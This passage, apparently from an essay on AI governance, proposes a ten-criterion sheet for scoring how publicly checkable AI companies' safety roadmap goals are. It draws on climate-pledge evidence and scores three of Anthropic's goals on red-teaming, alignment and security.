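| 8. Grader | The company alone | An outsider who sees part of the evidence or whom the company can veto | An outsider who sees the evidence and publishes a verdict freely | Experiment |
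| 9. Cost of a miss | Reputation only | A set cost, smaller than the cost of meeting the goal | A set cost that outweighs it | Comparison, with mixed results |
| 10. Ambition | An improvement on current practice | A named risk, but not the protection it calls for | The protection the risk calls for, and any remaining gap | Argument |

The sheet measures how well outsiders can hold a company to a goal. Meeting the goal earns no points, so a company could miss a very ambitious one and still score 20. Scorers should leave out any criterion that does not apply yet, such as reporting a miss when the deadline has not passed.

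If either the completion test or the original wording is missing, nobody can tell whether the company met the goal. Scorers should report a 0 on criterion 2 or 5 separately, because the total can hide it.

### How the company words the goal

The best reason to judge a roadmap by results rather than activities comes from renewable energy certificates, which let companies report large emissions cuts that probably never happened. An AI company could still meet this standard in name only by choosing a result that it can easily improve, such as the share of attacks its model blocks on a test the company wrote.

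A completion test matters because companies and outsiders read loose wording differently. Wang and colleagues found that Salesforce had credited itself with rewarding people who report AI flaws by citing a bug bounty programme, though it never said the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. These cases show how vague promises make it easier for companies to grade themselves generously, but nobody has tested whether precise promises make them do more. Even if a company names the evidence in advance, such as "an evaluation report", it can still decide afterwards what the report has to show.

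If a roadmap has dated steps, outsiders can see early on whether the company is falling behind. Three years before the deadline for the plastic packaging targets, yearly figures already showed that they were off track. Deadlines can also prompt companies to act, as the rush to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit suggests. But a company can fill the early steps with plans and reports and leave all the difficult work until the end.

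### Owners, resources and ambition

Unless a roadmap names who is responsible for each goal, no one in particular has to explain a miss. Stelling and colleagues argue for named risk owners, citing long practice in banking, aviation and nuclear power. They also found a step backwards at Google DeepMind, whose framework named three internal councils until 2025, when the company replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

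There is limited evidence that making someone responsible for a goal improves results. One study found that companies that tied executives' pay to sustainability goals cut emissions more, but another found signs that bonuses weaken the benefit of a difficult target. A company can also give someone a title without the power to do anything, so the sheet includes a minimum budget or staff, which Williams and Freund suggested for Anthropic's roadmap.

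Outsiders should measure a roadmap's ambition against the risk, because a company can double its security spending and still be unable to stop the attackers it expects. Comparing companies with each other does not solve this problem. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's stronger protections when the cost is similar, which could raise standards. But if every company's protections are too weak, matching the best of them will still not be enough.

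Asking companies for ambitious goals may not lead to more failures. Companies with demanding 2020 climate targets missed them no more often than other companies did, though this is only mildly reassuring because they chose their own targets. A company can also nominally meet the requirement for ambition by naming a threat that its existing protections already stop.

### Archives, change logs and misses

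Outsiders can't detect a revision without the old text, although an archive doesn't make a company keep its word. They can make up for a poor archive by saving their own dated copies, so criterion 5 is the easiest to enforce. A company that only wants to look open can archive its major versions and leave out the small edits between them.

A change log needs to be both well argued and complete. Stelling and colleagues praised the extensive public reasoning that Anthropic published when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, but Zhu found 27 material changes that the company's explanation did not mention. Even a complete log can mislead if the company calls a weaker promise a "clarification".

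There is strong evidence that companies play down their misses. Most firms that missed a 2020 climate target did not acknowledge it in their sustainability reports. There is no good evidence that prominently admitting a miss makes a company do better next time, so this criterion mainly helps outsiders learn whether the company met its target.

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to cover changes to the roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals". The report after August's is due by about February 2027, and readers can check whether Anthropic describes the alignment goal in it as missed or only as retired.

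### Graders and penalties

Independent grading has the best support, which comes from the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. The result applies best to questions of fact, such as whether a company built a prototype by a given date.

An outside review can also fail to assess results. Anthropic commissions one about once a year, but it will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's auditors had much the same task, and there is little sign that their audits helped.

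Anthropic's rules for reviewing its Risk Reports already provide a better model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. The reviewers comment on whether the redactions are justified. The policy does not ask them to grade roadmap goals, but adding that task would be a small step.

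The evidence on penalties is mixed, partly because most real penalties are tiny. Responsible Care had no sanctions and little effect on pollution, while better auditing in Gujarat mostly changed the behavior of plants that faced severe penalties. Sustainability-linked bonds fall between these extremes, since a company can miss its target and pay only slightly more interest. An AI company could set itself a similarly small penalty by promising a token donation whenever it misses a goal.

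Anthropic has set no such penalty for falling short. According to Williams and Freund, it said that doing so would "reflect poorly" on the company. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so the policy depends mainly on trust. An archive, a full change log and an independent grader would let outsiders rely less on trust.

### Comparison with existing lists

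The most detailed list of this kind is the United Nations High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2022), which covers net-zero pledges by companies, banks, cities and regions. The group's 17 members consulted more than 500 organisations over seven months.

The group asks for an absolute emissions target at least every five years, yearly reports against a baseline, an explanation of any change to the plan, and independent verification. It does not let companies count carbon credits towards their interim cuts. It wants companies to link executives' pay to climate results, and voluntary alliances to have a clear process for removing members that don't keep their commitments. Its version of criterion 10 requires a target to fit a modelled pathway that limits warming to 1.5°C, which is stricter than anything available for AI.

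Wang and colleagues recommend that each AI commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, suit the company's role in the industry, and let the public verify the result, for example through a report six months later. The sheet leaves out suitability because a company that writes its own roadmap can tailor it to its role. Suitability matters more for joint pledges such as the White House Accord.

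Archived versions and equal visibility for changes come from Tatlow, who recommended them after studying quiet revisions.

Much of the sheet therefore agrees with earlier lists, but this is weak evidence that the criteria work. The UN group relied on expert judgement and existing schemes, and its members did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. The group also asks companies to lobby in line with their pledges. That is a reasonable test of sincerity, but it doesn't fit a sheet for individual goals because it concerns a company's conduct as a whole.

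### Scoring three of Anthropic's goals

These scores use Anthropic's public wording and reports up to early December 2026:

| Criterion | Automated red-teaming (met) | Alignment (retired) | Security list (due July 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Result | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Completion test | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Date and steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Owner and resources | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Archive | 2 | 2 | 1 |
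| 6. Change log | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7. Misses | Not applicable | 1 | Not applicable |
| 8. Grader | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Cost of a miss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Ambition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11 of 18 (61%)** | **10 of 20 (50%)** | **8 of 18 (44%)** |

All three goals get one point for ownership because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the whole policy, including whether it has enough resources. None of the goals has a published minimum budget or staffing level.

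The red-teaming goal does best because it had a rival to beat and a test chosen in advance. It loses a point on ambition. Anthropic said the work could help it stay ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors", but the test compared its system with its bug bounty participants. Beating them is good evidence of progress, but a foreign intelligence service may be much more capable.

The alignment goal combined activities, such as checking training data, with a few intended results, such as using interpretability to find something that behavioural tests alone would miss. Anthropic had said in advance that its earlier red-teaming was too limited to count as thorough, so the new work had to go further, but it did not say how much further. The goal gets a point for outside grading because METR reviewed the alignment arguments in the Risk Report, although Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

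Anthropic's security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, some of which it keeps secret. Completing them would probably make the company more secure, since many security measures have a long record in other industries. But "a strong majority" is not a specific number, and the list can change. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security because it is building more of its own data centres.

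The reason is sensible, but adding items can make the list easier to pass. Suppose the list had 20 items and the pass mark was 75%, so Anthropic had to complete 15. If it added five items, it would need 19 of 25. If it completed all five new items, it could pass with only 14 of the original 20. A company can avoid this by setting a separate pass mark for the original items.

The archive also has no entry for the security goal that changed in October, although Anthropic says it moves goals there once it has "completed or meaningfully modified them". Readers therefore need a copy of the page saved before October to compare the versions.

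### Where two fair scorers could differ

A stricter scorer could reasonably take two points from each goal:

| Goal | Criterion | Reason to give one point less |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Result | Finding more jailbreaks does not by itself make the safeguards stronger |
| Red-teaming | Completion test | "More substantial in aggregate" does not say how to add up the findings |
| Alignment | Misses | Readers may not realise that a "retired" goal was partly missed |
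| Alignment | Grader | METR reviewed the Risk Report, not this goal |
| Security | Change log | The log does not say how the new items affect the pass mark |
| Security | Ambition | The goal may come too late for the risk |

Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it recommends that developers be able to protect their models even from leading states by then. It promises a significant improvement in its own security by 1 July 2027, but doesn't say how close this would bring it to that standard.

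The stricter totals are 9 of 18, 8 of 20 and 6 of 18. The order of the three goals stays the same, but each score falls by about ten percentage points. The gap between the alignment and security goals is smaller than that drop, so it means very little.

Disagreement on this scale is normal. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 yes-or-no questions, or 76%. About 53% of the final answers were "yes". Two people who answered at random, each saying "yes" 53% of the time, would agree on about half the questions:

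0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

Before the scorers discussed their answers, their agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. A scale with three options leaves even more room to differ. Two people should score each goal independently and publish both sets of scores with their reasons. If they disagree widely on the completion test, the company probably wrote a poor test.

### What to do when a company says nothing

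The sheet scores how a company sets and reports a goal. An outsider who also wants to count how many goals were met needs a rule for goals whose outcomes the company never reports. In the 2020 climate data, most of the non-reporting firms that researchers could check had missed their targets.

An outsider can list a goal as "unreported" if the company has not reported a result 30 days after the deadline, and as "missed" if it still has not done so after 90 days. Unreported goals count toward the total number of goals. If the company later shows that it finished on time, the outsider can change the result to "met" and note that the report was late. Goals that the company withdraws or rewords stay in the count under their original wording.

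If a company sets ten goals and reports six successes and one miss, it could claim a success rate of 86%, or six out of seven. Counting the three unreported goals as misses until the company accounts for them lowers the rate to 60%.

The two limits are conventions, but 30 days is enough time to write a short report. Anthropic took 19 days or less to report on each goal that has come due. For its two goals due on 1 January 2027, the limits would fall on 31 January and 1 April. The rule matters less for Anthropic's policy proposal due on 15 December, because anyone can see whether the company has published it.

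### How far does the climate evidence apply?

The criteria about records apply best to AI safety roadmaps, because Zhu found that AI companies made the same kinds of unannounced changes as companies with climate targets. Other lessons may not apply as well.

AI safety has no common unit, so an outsider can't add a security prototype to a policy paper the way they can add up tonnes of emissions from factories and lorries. Each safety goal therefore needs its own completion test, and readers can learn little from a company's overall success rate unless they can see how much each goal matters.

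Some evidence also has to stay secret. A steelmaker can publish its emissions without helping anyone attack it, but a list of security weaknesses would help thieves. An independent reviewer could read the list and publish only a verdict. Anthropic could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The reviewer could later use the hash to confirm that the company was still using the original list, without revealing its contents to the public.

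AI safety goals go out of date much faster than climate targets. The UN group expects companies to update their transition plans every five years, while the first goals on Anthropic's roadmap were due in about six weeks to sixteen months. Because the field changes so quickly, engineers will often find a better approach before the deadline. A revised safety goal is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than a revised climate target, and the reason for the change matters more. Yearly reports would also be too infrequent for goals with such short deadlines.

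Jiang and colleagues studied 1,041 firms, but only one major AI developer appears to publish a roadmap like this. Even if Anthropic is right that it met six of seven goals, that result is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%. That range assumes the goals were equally difficult and independent, which they were not, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

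The biggest difference is that a single safety failure may matter more than the average. If a company misses its emissions target by a tenth, the extra harm is roughly in proportion. But a thief trying to steal a model's weights needs only one way in, however many others the company has closed. Anthropic itself writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", yet it can meet its goal while leaving some of the list undone. A better test would name the items the company must complete and apply "a strong majority" only to the rest.

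### Would strict scoring lead to easy goals or silence?

A company that expects harsh grades may promise only what it is sure to deliver, or stop publishing goals. The shrinking market for sustainability-linked bonds is some evidence of this. So is Anthropic's old safety policy, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had become more dangerous.

The worry is strongest when a company loses points or money for missing a goal. On this sheet, a company that misses a goal and says so plainly gets full marks for criterion 7, and one that chooses an easy goal loses points for ambition. Most firms that openly admitted missing a 2020 climate target received no press coverage for it, though journalists could still write damaging headlines about misses.

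Companies can also protect ambitious goals by publishing how likely they think they are to meet each one. If a company gives ten unrelated goals a 70% chance each, it should miss about three, so outsiders would have a reason to treat a few misses as normal. It would meet all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), so a perfect record would suggest that the goals were easier than it had said.

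Anthropic already gives rough forecasts in words. For its alignment assessments, it had "high confidence" in the parts that did not involve interpretability and "moderate confidence" in those that did. It later reported success on interpretability but did less red-teaming than it had intended. One result can't show that its forecasts are poor, but percentages for every goal would let outsiders check their accuracy over time.

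Stopping developers from publishing nothing is harder. Scorers can give a developer without a roadmap 0 out of 20 instead of leaving it out of the table, so that a company can't improve its position by withdrawing. That works only if customers, staff or governments care about the table. A company that expects a low score anyway may see little reason to take part.

The UN group faced the same problem with climate pledges, since many large companies had made none and voluntary schemes were hard to enforce. It called for regulation, starting with the largest corporate emitters. Similar regulation for AI could require large developers to publish dated safety goals and report every result, but let them choose the goals. Some would choose easy ones, but none could avoid a bad score by publishing nothing.
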